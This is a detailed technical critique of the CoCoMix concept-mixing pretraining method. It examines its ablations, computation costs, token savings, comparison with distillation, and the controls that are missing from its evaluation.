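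The feedback-only version keeps the concept head, TopK, W and the extra positions but leaves out the labels. Without labels, the 32,768 entries have no connection to GPT-2's concepts, and the model can use them for anything. This version is the best control in the experiment because it has the same number of parameters as the full model and uses the same amount of computation to predict a token. Its small gain suggests that most of CoCoMix's improvement comes from the labels, not from the added weights or positions.

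The size of the improvement is harder to judge because the ordinary model in this ablation has the same hidden width as the full model (512) but about 16 million fewer parameters. The full method lowers perplexity by 0.6 points compared with an ordinary model with 69 million parameters. The gap in the ablation is probably larger, since an ordinary model with 53 million parameters would normally do worse than one with 69 million.

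The full model does better than the model trained with the concept loss alone, but it also has more parameters and more positions. These additions do little when concepts are fed back without the concept loss, but they might do more when the labels make the entries meaningful. Widening the concept-loss model's layers to bring it to 69 million parameters would show how much of the advantage comes from the concept vector.

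The ablation supports the claim that, at the smallest model size, combining concept learning and interleaving works better than either alone. This is weaker than the claim in the conference paper's abstract, which calls the combination "critical" to the gains. Each version seems to have been run only once, and Tack and colleagues don't report the same test for the two larger models, where the concept head is a much smaller share of the parameters and 18 layers process the concept vectors instead of four.

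### Interleaving or adding

CoCoMix could also add the concept vector to the hidden state, which would keep the sequence at its original length. If the hidden state at "the" were (0.5, −1.0), adding the concept vector (2.7, 1.2) would give (3.2, 0.2), and the upper layers would receive only this sum. Researchers who steer trained language models often similarly add a concept vector to the hidden state.

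Adding the concept vector to the hidden state is much like inserting an extra feed-forward block. The feed-forward block in a typical transformer layer expands the hidden state into a list about four times as long, applies a simple nonlinear function, shrinks the result back to the original width and adds it to the hidden state. The concept head, TopK and W do the same, except that their list is sparse and has 32,768 entries instead of about 2,048, and the concept loss assigns each entry a meaning.

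Tack and colleagues tested both approaches on the smallest model. Both adding and interleaving outperformed the ordinary 53-million-parameter model, and interleaving did best, though the paper again shows only curves. They suggest that a separate vector lets the model explicitly recognise the concepts and use them more effectively. Interleaving does let the upper layers weigh the hidden state and the concept vector separately, which is harder after adding because many different pairs of vectors have the same sum.

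Interleaving also gives the upper layers twice as many positions, and extra positions can help even when they carry no useful content. The small gain from feeding back alone suggests this effect is weak here, and CoCoMix also did better than pause tokens, which add positions without any concepts. But neither test compares adding with interleaving at equal computation. A model that uses adding and has an extra layer or two might do as well as one that uses interleaving.

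The model in *NCP-ArchPreview Technical Report* (2026) predicts concepts that each cover several tokens, and adds each one to the hidden states of several consecutive tokens instead of interleaving it with them. It starts adding a concept only after the hidden states used to predict it, so the concept can't leak information into its own prediction. Adding concepts this way doesn't lengthen the sequence, whereas interleaving them in CoCoMix gives every token two positions in the upper layers. Interleaving is worthwhile only if its lower perplexity justifies the extra computation.

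## Whether it saves training data and whether it saves computation

CoCoMix matches an ordinary model of the same size after fewer training tokens, but each token takes more computation. The largest model that Tack and colleagues trained needed 21.5% fewer tokens to match the ordinary model. By the estimate below, reaching that point still took about 1.3 times as much computation as the ordinary model's whole run.

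### The 200-billion-token runs

Tack and colleagues trained an ordinary model and a CoCoMix model at each of the three sizes, using 200 billion tokens of OpenWebText for every run. They measured perplexity on held-out text from the corpus throughout training. At the largest size, CoCoMix reached the ordinary model's final perplexity after about 157 billion tokens, 43 billion fewer than the ordinary model used. They also report that its advantage grew during training.

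They then compared the models on seven other tasks. Two are scored by perplexity: LAMBADA, which tests the prediction of a passage's last word, and WikiText-103, which consists of Wikipedia articles. The other five are multiple-choice tests scored by accuracy: HellaSwag (choosing a sensible continuation), PIQA (everyday physics), SIQA (social situations), ARC-Easy (school science) and WinoGrande (working out which of two people or things a sentence refers to).

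The table shows how much CoCoMix changed each score in Tack and colleagues' experiments. Each task has three results, one per model size, and the columns sort them by strength of result, not by model size. A negative number means that perplexity improved or that accuracy worsened.

| Task | Measure | Weakest result | Middle result | Strongest result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenWebText | Perplexity | −0.2 | −0.3 | −0.7 |
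| LAMBADA | Perplexity | −1.0 | −1.5 | −1.5 |
| WikiText-103 | Perplexity | −0.2 | −1.1 | −1.4 |
| HellaSwag | Accuracy (points) | +0.3 | +1.2 | +1.2 |
| PIQA | Accuracy (points) | +0.1 | +0.1 | +0.3 |
| SIQA | Accuracy (points) | −0.5 | +0.1 | +0.7 |
| ARC-Easy | Accuracy (points) | +0.4 | +1.5 | +2.4 |
| WinoGrande | Accuracy (points) | +0.3 | +2.8 | +5.7 |

CoCoMix did better in 23 of the 24 comparisons. Tack and colleagues say it "consistently and significantly" improves performance, but they report no significance tests, and some of the gains are tiny. PIQA's standard validation set has 1,838 questions, so a gain of 0.1 points means about two more correct answers.

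The largest gains are on WinoGrande, where guessing scores 50%. After 20 billion tokens, the ordinary models of all three sizes scored between 50.0% and 50.9%, so they had learned almost nothing useful for this task. With 1,267 validation questions, a score near 50% has a standard error of about 1.4 points, and the difference between two such scores has a standard error of up to 2 points. Chance could therefore easily produce the gain of 2.8 points, but probably not the gain of 5.7 points.

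*Almost Free State Prediction Separation* (Langford, Godey and colleagues, 2026) left single-task scores out of its comparison of models with 1 billion parameters because the differences fell within the margin of error. The perplexity results are better evidence for CoCoMix than single-task scores, since they average over many more predictions and all nine improved.

### Fewer tokens or fewer passes

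"Sample efficiency" in this experiment counts every token a model reads, including repeated text. Tack and colleagues don't give the size of OpenWebText, which is usually estimated at about 9 billion tokens with GPT-2's tokenizer. Liu, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Next Concept Prediction in Discrete Latent Space Leads to Stronger Language Models*, trained GPT-2-style models on 8 billion tokens of it, which fits that estimate.

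If the corpus has 9 billion tokens, the ordinary model made about 22 passes over it in training, and CoCoMix matched that model after about 17. The 43 billion tokens saved are then nearly five repeat passes over the same web pages.

Saving new text would matter more to developers who are running out of it. In *The State-Prediction Separation Hypothesis*, Monea, Godey and colleagues (2026) cite a projection that high-quality human writing will run out, and give this as a reason to learn more from each token. To show that CoCoMix helps with this, Tack and colleagues would have to limit the amount of distinct text, for example by training CoCoMix on 7 billion distinct tokens and an ordinary model on 9 billion, with the same number of passes over each.

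Rereading might also explain part of the gain. A model that reads the same pages 22 times can start to memorize them, so further passes help it less and less on new pages. A second training task sometimes slows memorization, whatever the task is. Comparing perplexity on the training text and the held-out text would show whether this happened, but Tack and colleagues report only held-out perplexity. Slower memorization can't be the whole explanation, because CoCoMix also did better after 20 billion tokens, or about two passes.

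The token count also excludes the text used to train GPT-2 and its SAE, but this matters little in practice because anyone can now reuse both.

### How firm the 21.5% is

The 21.5% figure, like the 17.5% for attribution labels, comes from one run of each method and from curves that are nearly flat at the end, so it could depend heavily on chance.

Langford and colleagues' results allow a rough check on whether noise could explain CoCoMix's 21.5% saving in tokens. They trained the same ordinary model to 100 billion and to 150 billion tokens, and its loss fell from 2.8957 to 2.8742. At that rate, saving 21.5% of the tokens corresponds to a loss difference of only about 0.013, or 1.3% in perplexity. They treat a loss difference of 0.0018 as noise, which corresponds to about 3% of the tokens. If CoCoMix's runs vary by a similar amount, noise alone wouldn't produce its saving.

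That comparison is rough, because Langford and colleagues trained on different text and mostly did single runs. Once a model has trained on the same text 15 or 20 times, its loss probably falls more slowly, so the same amount of noise would correspond to more tokens.

The 21.5% is, if anything, too low, because it comes from comparing an unfinished CoCoMix run with a finished ordinary one. Training usually ends with a falling learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the weights), which lowers the loss noticeably. Tack and colleagues reduced the rate gradually to 10% of its maximum, but it was still at about 20% when the CoCoMix run reached 157 billion tokens. A run planned to stop there would probably have ended with a lower perplexity.

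### Which weights count

Tack and colleagues matched the models by "active" parameters, the weights a model uses for any one token. This count leaves out nearly all of W, the matrix that builds the concept vector. At 1.38 billion parameters, W has 67 million weights, of which the count includes 65,536. An ordinary model with the same number of stored weights would be about 5% larger than the one in the experiment. The difference would be 9% at 386 million parameters and 24% at 69 million.

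A 24% difference in parameters could matter. After 20 billion tokens, the ordinary models had a perplexity of 25.3 with 69 million parameters and 16.3 with 386 million. If perplexity fell in a straight line on logarithmic scales between those sizes, an ordinary model with 24% more parameters than the smallest would score about 23.9, better than the smallest CoCoMix model's 24.7. The same estimate at the middle size gives about 16.2 for the enlarged ordinary model and 15.9 for CoCoMix, so the difference in parameters matters much less there.

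Comparing models with the same number of active weights is a reasonable way to keep work per token similar, but it doesn't do that for CoCoMix models, because they use most of their weights twice.

### Computation per token

A transformer layer of width d has about 12d² weights, with 4d² in the attention block and 8d² in the feed-forward block. Each weight is used in one multiplication and one addition per position, so multiplying the number of weights by the number of positions gives a good estimate of the computation. The output layer adds 50,257 × d weights, one for each pair of a vocabulary token and a number in the hidden state.

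The ordinary model with 1.38 billion parameters has 24 layers of width 2,096. Each layer takes 12 × 2,096², or 52.7 million, operations per token, counting a multiplication and an addition together as one. The 24 layers take 1,265 million and the output layer 105 million, for a total of 1,371 million.

CoCoMix is slightly narrower, at 2,048, so a layer takes 50.3 million operations for one position. The six lower layers process one position per token and the 18 upper layers process two, so each token requires 42 layer computations instead of 24, which take 2,114 million operations. The output layer adds 103 million and the concept head 67 million. The total is 2,284 million, 1.67 times as many as in the ordinary model.

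| Model size | Layer computations per token (ordinary) | Layer computations per token (CoCoMix) | Operations per token (ordinary) | Operations per token (CoCoMix) | Ratio | Token saving needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 69 million | 8 | 12 | 69 million | 80 million | 1.17 | 14% |
| 386 million | 24 | 42 | 385 million | 614 million | 1.59 | 37% |
| 1.38 billion | 24 | 42 | 1,371 million | 2,284 million | 1.67 | 40% |

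All the figures in the table are calculated from the layer counts and widths that Tack and colleagues give. At the largest size, CoCoMix needed 78.5% as many tokens as the ordinary model to reach the same perplexity, but 1.67 times as much computation per token. It therefore took about 31% more computation in total (0.785 × 1.67 = 1.31).

The ratio is much lower at the smallest size because only half of the layers process the longer sequence, and because the concept head takes up so many of the weights that CoCoMix's layers are much narrower than the ordinary model's.

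According to the Papernotes summary of the paper's conference version, Tack and colleagues count 2.88 × 10¹⁸ operations for the smallest ordinary model and 3.37 × 10¹⁸ for the smallest CoCoMix model over 20 billion tokens, which is also a ratio of 1.17. The totals match too, if the run had 40,000 batches of 524,288 tokens (about 21 billion in all) and each multiplication and addition counts separately.

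This match suggests that the published count covers only the forward pass, in which the model makes its predictions. Training also needs a backward pass, which takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass. Including it roughly triples both totals but doesn't change their ratio.

Both counts leave out the work of comparing each position with every earlier one. That work grows with the square of the sequence length, so doubling the sequence quadruples it in the upper layers. Including it raises the ratio from 1.17 to about 1.23 at the smallest size and from 1.67 to about 1.72 at the largest.

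According to the Papernotes summary, CoCoMix reached the ordinary model's final perplexity after 141 of 200 billion tokens, with less total computation. The summary doesn't give the model size, but only the smallest of the three fits, because at the other two the extra computation per token would outweigh the 29.5% saving in tokens. If that is right, the smallest CoCoMix model used about 18% less computation than the ordinary model of the same size, not counting the computation needed to produce the labels.

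### The cost of the labels

GPT-2 has to process every training token to produce the concept labels. Its forward pass takes about 124 million operations per token, and the SAE's encoder takes 25 million. The backward pass through the upper half of GPT-2 takes another 81 million, and turning the result into a slope for each concept takes 25 million. The total is about 255 million per token, assuming the method that needs the least computation, which handles a whole passage in one backward pass.

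Training the smallest CoCoMix model takes about 241 million operations per token, including its backward pass, so making the labels takes more computation than training the model. The labels add about 14% to the training computation at 386 million parameters and about 4% at 1.38 billion. For the largest model, this raises the total computation from 1.31 to about 1.36 times the ordinary model's.

The labels don't depend on the model that CoCoMix is training, so they can be computed once and stored. Each label takes 15 bits, and four labels for each of 9 billion tokens would fill less than 70 gigabytes. Spread over 22 passes through the same text, the labelling would take about 12 million operations per token read. The smallest model would then keep most of its computational saving, provided that every pass divides the text into the same passages. If GPT-2 relabelled the text on every pass,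 the smallest model would need about 1.7 times as much computation as the ordinary one. Tack and colleagues don't describe how they produced the labels during training.

### A larger ordinary model with the same computation

All these ratios compare models of the same size. But someone with enough computation to train a CoCoMix model with 386 million parameters could instead train an ordinary model with 614 million, which takes the same number of operations per token.

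Tack and colleagues didn't train such a model, but their results after 20 billion tokens allow an estimate. Ordinary models reached a perplexity of 16.3 with 386 million parameters and 14.3 with 1.38 billion. On the same straight-line assumption as before, one with 614 million parameters would reach about 15.5, compared with 15.9 for CoCoMix. At the smallest size, the matching ordinary model would have 80 million parameters and an estimated perplexity of 24.3, compared with 24.7 for CoCoMix.

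These estimates are probably generous to CoCoMix. Extra parameters help less as models grow, so the real curve would lie below the straight line. The evidence is still indirect, because it comes from single runs of models that also differ in depth and learning rate. There is no larger ordinary model to compare with the largest CoCoMix model.

A CoCoMix model has fewer weights than an ordinary model that uses the same amount of computation, which would help on a device with little memory. But during generation, its upper layers have to store information about twice as many earlier positions. At the largest size, this stored information takes about 1.7 times as much memory as in the ordinary model.

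### Extra positions without concepts

Pause tokens add positions but no information about the text, so they can be used to measure how much the extra positions help without concepts. Tack and colleagues inserted one after every token, at the same layer where CoCoMix inserts its concept vectors, in a 69-million-parameter model trained on 20 billion tokens. According to Papernotes, the pause-token model scored 25.1, compared with 25.3 for the ordinary model and 24.7 for CoCoMix (lower is better). Extra positions account for about a third of the improvement at this size. If the pause-token model was as wide as the ordinary one, it also took more operations than CoCoMix (about 87 million per token, compared with 80 million).

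Monea and colleagues found larger gains from extra positions. They insert one learned token after every text token, starting at the first layer, and only these extra positions predict the next token. They theorize that this helps because an ordinary hidden state must both predict the next token and store information for later positions. In their main design, later tokens can read the extra positions for only a short time, so these positions specialize in prediction.

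They trained models with 53 million to 1.68 billion parameters on 20 billion tokens of FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages. One control keeps the extra positions permanently readable, as CoCoMix does in its upper layers.

| Design | Reduction in loss, small model | Reduction in loss, large model |
|---|---|---|
| CoCoMix (69 million and 1.38 billion parameters) | 0.024 | 0.028 |
| Extra positions that stay readable (53 million and 1.68 billion) | 0.034 | 0.047 |
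| Extra positions that later tokens can read only briefly (53 million and 1.68 billion) | 0.042 | 0.068 |

The CoCoMix figures are logarithms of the perplexities that Tack and colleagues report after the same number of tokens. The comparison isn't exact, because the training text and passage lengths differ, and Monea and colleagues' extra positions pass through every layer. Their main design takes about 1.7 to 2 times as much computation as an ordinary model, and the version that stays readable takes about 2.5 times as much. Most of their results come from single runs, but they repeated one comparison, at 131 million parameters and 10 billion tokens, with three different random starts and found the advantage significant.

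Extra positions without concepts can thus lower the loss by more than CoCoMix does. The benefit of extra positions also grew with model size in those experiments, but Tack and colleagues tested pause tokens only at their smallest model size. Their two larger models process the extra positions in a greater share of their layers. The concepts might therefore contribute less to the 21.5% saving than the small-scale test suggests. Training a pause-token model with 1.38 billion parameters would show whether they do.

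Langford and colleagues show how much difference it makes to count the computation. Their paper, which shares several researchers with Monea and colleagues', first appeared on 3 September 2026 as *Free Pause Tokens*. They add a second stream of computation at each position. It starts from the same learned vector everywhere, reads what the model has stored about the text and makes the prediction. Nothing else can read this stream, so the sequence doesn't get longer and generating text takes almost no extra time. Training takes about 1.9 times as many operations and 1.57 times as long on their hardware.

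After 100 billion tokens, Langford and colleagues' model with 1 billion parameters had a loss of 2.8673, against 2.8957 for the ordinary model. This gain of 0.028 is about the same as CoCoMix's at 1.38 billion parameters. They also estimate that, in the same training time, the ordinary model would read 157 billion tokens and reach a loss of about 2.872, which cuts the gain to 0.005. With the same number of operations, the ordinary model would be ahead by 0.006.

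Adding the second stream late gave more benefit for the extra computation. When it was used only for the last 25% of the tokens, training took 1.14 times as long as ordinary training, and the loss was still 0.013 lower than that of an ordinary model trained for the same time. Most of the gain from the second stream came within about 15 billion tokens of switching it on. A similar schedule might suit CoCoMix, since adding concept vectors for only the last quarter of training would cut the extra computation at the largest size from 67% to about 17%. Nobody seems to have tried this, and it might fail if the model needs to learn to predict concepts early.

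### Evidence from other groups

No other group appears to have published a replication of CoCoMix, so the 21.5% figure comes from one pair of runs by its designers.

The closest independent evidence is from Liu and colleagues' ConceptLM, which is also trained to predict concepts alongside tokens. It learns its own concepts instead of taking them from a reference model. Each concept covers four tokens, so the layers that predict concepts process only one position for every four tokens. Liu and colleagues report that ConceptLM matched their largest ordinary model (1.5 billion parameters) with 76% of the training tokens and 81% of the computation.

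The ConceptLM experiments also included ordinary models with two extra layers, to check whether ConceptLM's additional parameters explain its advantage. At the largest size, perplexity on OpenWebText was 14.99 for the ordinary model, 14.94 with the extra layers and 14.40 for ConceptLM. These runs used 8 billion tokens, probably less than one pass over the corpus, so training on fewer tokens would mean using less new text. These results support the general idea of predicting concepts, but not the use of SAE features or interleaving, since ConceptLM uses neither.

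Using more text to save computation can also make sense. Nous Research's token superposition has a model read and predict groups of tokens during the first part of training. It needed about 2 trillion tokens to reach the loss that an ordinary run reached with 1.05 trillion, but Nous Research reports that it cuts training time by a factor of two to three. A developer with plenty of text and few chips would prefer that method. CoCoMix at 1.38 billion parameters suits a developer who is short of text, but only if it also saves data on text that the model hasn't already read many times.

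## What a larger model gains from a smaller model's concepts

CoCoMix's concept labels come from GPT-2, which has 124 million parameters, but the largest model trained on them has 1.38 billion. On the same straight-line assumption as before, an ordinary model of GPT-2's size would have a perplexity of about 22 on OpenWebText after 20 billion tokens. The ordinary model with 1.38 billion parameters already does much better, at 14.3, so it isn't obvious why GPT-2's labels should help a model that size.

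### Distillation and weak-to-strong supervision

In knowledge distillation, a student model learns to match a teacher model's next-token probabilities. Ordinary training uses only the token that came next in the text, while distillation also uses the teacher's probability for every other token.

In the example from the first section, the model gave "all", "the", "your" and "that" probabilities of 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08. Suppose this model is the student, and its teacher gives the same words 0.6, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.1. The distillation loss is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which multiplies each teacher probability by the logarithm of its ratio to the student's and adds up the results. Here the sum is 0.19 − 0.12 + 0.06 + 0.02 = 0.15, and it would be zero if the two models agreed exactly. Tack and colleagues trained distilled models to compare with CoCoMix, using GPT-2 as the teacher.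 They multiplied the KL divergence by 0.1 and added it to the next-token loss. In this example, that would raise the loss from 0.82 to 0.84.

Developers usually distil a large model into a small one, and the student's size limits what it can learn. Sarkar and Deka (2026), in *Geometric Limits of Knowledge Distillation*, distilled a model with a hidden width of 1,024 into narrower ones. They estimate that a student of width 128 has room for about 3,400 of the teacher's 28,700 SAE features. Simple classifiers could still recognise broad categories such as French, legal text or sports writing from the narrow student's hidden states almost as well as from the teacher's. The largest CoCoMix model has a width of 2,048, compared with GPT-2's 768, so it should have plenty of room for GPT-2's concepts.

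In weak-to-strong supervision, a stronger model learns from labels supplied by a weaker one. Lu and Liu (2026), in *Strong Teacher Not Needed*, count a teacher as weaker if it has fewer parameters, was trained on fewer tokens or has a higher training loss. By parameter count, GPT-2 is weaker than the CoCoMix models with 386 million and 1.38 billion parameters but stronger than the one with 69 million.

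Distillation from a weak teacher keeps the student's loss on real text above the minimum, however long it trains. Suppose "tickets are sold on the" continues with "website" 60% of the time and "day" 40%, but the teacher, GPT-2, gives each of them 30% and spreads the other 40% over words that never occur there. The student minimises its combined loss by giving "website" 57%, "day" 39% and the wrong words 4%. Its average loss on real text is then 0.71, while the lowest possible is 0.67.

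CoCoMix avoids this problem because GPT-2's concepts are targets for the concept head only. Bad labels could waste some of the lower layers' capacity, but they don't pull the next-token probabilities towards GPT-2's. The labels also differ from those used in distillation, which are 50,257 probabilities that depend only on the preceding text. CoCoMix instead uses the indices of four concepts, chosen using the true next token.

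### The comparison after 20 billion tokens

Tack and colleagues trained an ordinary, a distilled and a CoCoMix model at each size on 20 billion tokens of OpenWebText. The last two columns show the average of the three perplexities and the average of the five multiple-choice accuracies.

| Model size | Method | OpenWebText | LAMBADA | WikiText-103 | Average perplexity | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
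| 69 million | Ordinary | 25.3 | 107.6 | 52.3 | 61.8 | 42.7% |
| 69 million | Distillation | 25.2 | 99.3 | 51.0 | 58.5 | 42.8% |
| 69 million | CoCoMix | 24.7 | 99.1 | 50.9 | 58.2 | 42.9% |
| 386 million | Ordinary | 16.3 | 26.3 | 29.9 | 24.2 | 46.8% |
| 386 million | Distillation | 16.4 | 24.6 | 29.1 | 23.4 | 47.0% |
| 386 million | CoCoMix | 15.9 | 19.3 | 29.1 | 21.4 | 47.5% |
| 1.38 billion | Ordinary | 14.3 | 16.6 | 25.0 | 18.6 | 48.7% |
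| 1.38 billion | Distillation | 14.2 | 16.6 | 24.9 | 18.5 | 49.1% |
| 1.38 billion | CoCoMix | 13.9 | 15.4 | 24.9 | 18.1 | 49.7% |

Tack and colleagues emphasise the middle size, where CoCoMix lowers average perplexity by 2.8 points and distillation lowers it by only 0.8. LAMBADA accounts for 7.0 points of CoCoMix's total reduction of 8.2 across the three datasets. Averaged over the other two datasets, perplexity is 23.1 for the ordinary model, 22.8 for the distilled one and 22.5 for CoCoMix.

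The LAMBADA result at 386 million parameters is also out of line with the other sizes. CoCoMix cuts perplexity by 27% at that size, but by only 8% at 69 million and 7% at 1.38 billion. Nothing in the method explains a peak at the middle size, so chance probably contributed. The large gain also didn't last in the runs of 200 billion tokens, where CoCoMix gained at most 1.5 points on LAMBADA at any size.

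The results are more consistent on OpenWebText, where CoCoMix lowers perplexity by 0.6, 0.4 and 0.4 points from the smallest model size to the largest, while distillation changes it by no more than 0.1 in either direction. CoCoMix is also more accurate than distillation in 11 of the 15 comparisons, ties in one and is less accurate in three, but most of the differences are under one point.

CoCoMix's advantage over distillation is small when GPT-2 is the larger model (an average perplexity of 58.2 against 58.5). When GPT-2 is the smaller model, the advantage is clearer on OpenWebText and LAMBADA. This is roughly what one would expect if concepts suit weak-to-strong supervision better than next-token probabilities do. However, by the earlier estimate, CoCoMix does 1.6 to 1.7 times as much computation per token at the two larger sizes, and the distilled models had no extra positions. CoCoMix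 also outperformed distillation combined with pause tokens, but Tack and colleagues tested this only at 69 million parameters, where GPT-2 is the stronger model.

### Whether distillation had a fair chance

The weight on the teacher matters a great deal in distillation. Lu and Liu write the combined loss as (1 − α) times the next-token loss plus α times the distillation loss. Tack and colleagues used a weight of 0.1, which corresponds to an α of about 0.09. They report that this weight consistently worked well but don't give results for other weights.

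Lu and Liu tried values of α from 0.2 to 1 with teachers and students of 0.7, 1.7, 3.8 and 8.0 billion parameters. Weak teachers usually worked best at 0.2, the lowest value they tried, so 0.09 seems reasonable for the two larger models. It may be too low for distillation into the smallest model, because GPT-2 is 1.8 times that model's size. When Lu and Liu trained a student of 0.7 billion parameters with a teacher of 1.7 billion, the best α for perplexity was 0.6.

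They also trained a student of 8.0 billion parameters with a teacher of 0.7 billion, about the same ratio as between CoCoMix's largest model and GPT-2. Both models trained on 50 billion tokens. Compared with ordinary training, the student's perplexity was 3.2% worse on held-out text from the training corpus but 1.4% better on average across 11 other collections. Its average accuracy on 15 tests was 0.3% lower. Each figure is the best result from six values of α, so the figures make distillation look slightly better than it is.

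The distilled model with 386 million parameters follows the same pattern. Its perplexity is 0.6% worse than the ordinary model's on OpenWebText, 2.7% better on WikiText-103 and 6.5% better on LAMBADA, much as other work on weak teachers suggests. CoCoMix also improves perplexity on OpenWebText, by 2.5%, which is the hardest of these improvements to get from a weak teacher.

A larger reference model might not supply better concepts. Lu and Liu found that a student with 1.7 billion parameters gained 4.3% in accuracy from a teacher of its own size but only 2.8% from one with 8.0 billion, when both teachers were trained on 300 billion tokens. Tack and colleagues took concepts only from GPT-2, so the best size for a reference model is unknown.

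### Training on mathematics

All the models in the table trained on text similar to GPT-2's training data. To test labels from a model less suited to the training text, Tack and colleagues trained ordinary, distilled and CoCoMix models on OpenWebMath, a collection of mathematical web pages. GPT-2 and its SAE stayed the same.

The distilled model fell behind the ordinary model partway through training, while CoCoMix stayed ahead of the ordinary model. Tack and colleagues explain that distillation hurts once the student predicts better than its teacher, which would happen early on mathematical text that GPT-2 handles poorly. The paper shows these results only as curves, so the size of CoCoMix's gain is unclear.

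The test makes it less likely that CoCoMix merely passes on GPT-2's knowledge of OpenWebText. It doesn't show that GPT-2 has useful mathematical concepts, because an SAE concept for brackets, lists or formal writing could be enough to help. Comparing how often each concept became a label on this corpus and on OpenWebText would be informative.

### Does selection remove GPT-2's mistakes?

According to Tack and colleagues, distillation passes on everything the weak model predicts, including its errors, whereas CoCoMix uses only the helpful concepts. The attribution score could do this filtering. Suppose GPT-2 gives "phone" a probability of 0.6 and "website" only 0.05. Distillation trains the student to give "phone" the higher probability too. But if the next word is "website", the attribution score selects the concepts that raised the probability of "website", even though that probability was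 low.

The main evidence for this explanation is that attribution labels worked better than activation labels, but that comparison used models with 69 million parameters. GPT-2 is stronger than those models, so the result doesn't show whether filtering matters for a model stronger than GPT-2. Repeating the comparison at 386 million and 1.38 billion parameters would show this. If filtering is the reason, the gap between the two kinds of label should widen as the trained model grows.

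The trained model could also filter concepts later, when it builds its concept vector. Tack and colleagues conjecture that the weak-to-strong results were possible because the model learned to ignore ineffective concepts, such as the 5.8% whose columns in W were almost zero in the 386-million-parameter model.

This seems too weak a mechanism to explain much. The other 94.2% of the columns were not near zero, and a column has the same length in every context, while a concept from GPT-2 can mislead in one sentence and help in the next. A short column also doesn't switch off the concept loss, so the lower layers still have to learn to predict a useless concept whenever it is a label. As noted earlier, the short columns might just belong to rarely selected concepts. Measuring the share of near-zero columns at all three sizes would help, since a stronger model should have more concepts to ignore.

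### Sparse labels or whole hidden states

Concepts may help because they are easier to learn than the hidden states they come from. Tack and colleagues tested this with 69-million-parameter models. They replaced the concept head with a two-layer network that predicted all 768 numbers of GPT-2's hidden state, then compressed that prediction into a vector and inserted it into the sequence as CoCoMix does. They tried three losses, based on absolute differences, squared differences and the angle between the predicted and true vectors. All three did worse than CoCoMix.

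Their explanation is that a hidden state contains noise, which the SAE removes by keeping only the meaningful parts. The SAE does simplify the task, but the earlier test on GPT-4 showed that an SAE can also remove information the model uses.

The comparison also doesn't separate the effect of sparsity from the effect of using the next token, because the concept labels are sparse and depend on the next token, while the hidden state is dense and depends only on the text so far. Comparing hidden-state prediction with CoCoMix's activation labels would isolate the effect of sparsity, because neither target uses the next token.

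The choice of loss may matter too. If one number in a hidden state is 50 and another is 1, a squared loss penalises a 2% error in the first as much as missing the second altogether. Training might therefore mostly reduce errors in a few large numbers. The best weight for this loss may also differ from the best weight for the concept loss, and Tack and colleagues don't state whether they tuned it separately. The result supports SAE labels over the simplest alternative, but rescaling the numbers before computing the loss might narrow the gap.

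### The missing control

The gain might have little to do with concepts. Any extra label correlated with the next token, as attribution labels are, could help by training the lower layers directly, even if no one could interpret the label.

Tack and colleagues report no experiment with random or shuffled concepts. The version of CoCoMix that feeds concepts back without the concept loss can't serve as this control, since it has no labels. Consistently renumbering all the concepts wouldn't be a control either, because training starts with no link between concept numbers and their meanings, so the model would learn the new numbering just as easily.

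Three other kinds of label would each test a different explanation.

| Labels | Information they keep | What a similar gain would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| CoCoMix's labels, moved at random to other positions | How often each concept is a label | The extra loss helps whatever its content, perhaps by slowing memorization |
| Four arbitrary numbers, fixed for each token in the vocabulary and assigned according to the true next token | Which token comes next | An extra next-token target in the middle of the model is enough |
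| Entries chosen by attribution from an SAE with random directions | Some of GPT-2's hidden state, without learned features | GPT-2's information helps, but the SAE's features don't matter |

The arbitrary-number test would be the most informative because it needs neither GPT-2 nor an SAE. If arbitrary numbers worked as well as CoCoMix, the gain would not be a weak-to-strong effect. Distillation's poor results don't rule this out, because distillation acts on the model's final predictions, while the concept loss acts on a middle layer.

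A teacher's labels can also help when the teacher has no advantage in size or training data. Lu and Liu distilled a model into a second one that had the same size, corpus and number of training tokens, and differed only in its random seed. The student's perplexity improved by 1.0% on the training corpus and 3.5% elsewhere. The true next token is a single draw from many possible continuations, while a teacher's probabilities also show which others were plausible, so they can be easier to learn from. Concept labels offer a similar benefit when related words share them. An untrained model treats "website" and "page" as unrelated tokens, but both might have the label "web address".

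### Whether next-token prediction is enough

The case for CoCoMix assumes that next-token prediction is a slow way to learn concepts. Some theoretical work shows that, under certain conditions, it learns them anyway. Liu, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *I Predict Therefore I Am*, a different team from the one behind ConceptLM, assume that hidden concepts, such as topic or tone, generate both the preceding text x and the next token. They then prove that a model that predicts the next token well has a final hidden state f(x) of approximately this form:

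f(x) ≈ A [log p(c_i | x)] + b

Each c_i is one possible combination of values for all the concepts, and the brackets list each combination's log-probability given the text. The matrix A and the vector b are the same for every text. With a single concept, such as whether a text is French, the formula reduces to a fixed direction multiplied by the log-odds of French. A text that is 90% likely to be French lies 2.2 units further along that direction than one that is 50% likely. A linear classifier can therefore detect the concept from the hidden state.

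The proof assumes enough training data, a sufficiently flexible model, successful training, and text that almost completely determines the concepts behind it. With many concepts, there are far more combinations than hidden-state dimensions, so the formula alone doesn't guarantee that every concept can be recovered.

The theorem doesn't give the number of tokens a model needs, so CoCoMix could still be useful if it reached the same hidden states with fewer tokens. GPT-2 learned by next-token prediction, and the SAE then found all 32,768 concepts in its hidden states. A model eleven times its size would presumably learn most of them without help, so the labels can mainly speed up its learning.

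Tack and colleagues report that CoCoMix's advantage grew during 200 billion tokens of training. If the method only sped up learning, that advantage should eventually shrink. Either training stopped well before the ordinary model would have caught up, or part of the gain comes from something else, such as the extra positions.

The same theoretical work also gives a reason to doubt that SAE entries are clean concepts. Liu and colleagues trained four types of SAE, including a TopK version, on the final hidden states of models with up to 2.8 billion parameters. They also trained a classifier to recognise each of 27 concepts for which they had pairs of examples differing in just one respect, then looked for the SAE entry that best tracked each classifier's probability. The average correlation was below 0.8 for every type of SAE, where 1 is a perfect match. CoCoMix's SAE reads a middle layer of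 a different model, GPT-2, but its labels are probably also imperfect versions of what that model learned.

### When concepts appear during training

How much time the labels could save depends on when a model would learn the concepts without them. Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025) studied this in *Crosscoding Through Time*, using three models with about 1 billion parameters each. They trained crosscoders, a variant of the SAE that learns one shared list of features for several checkpoints (copies of a model saved during training), which show when a feature appears and when it starts to matter for a task.

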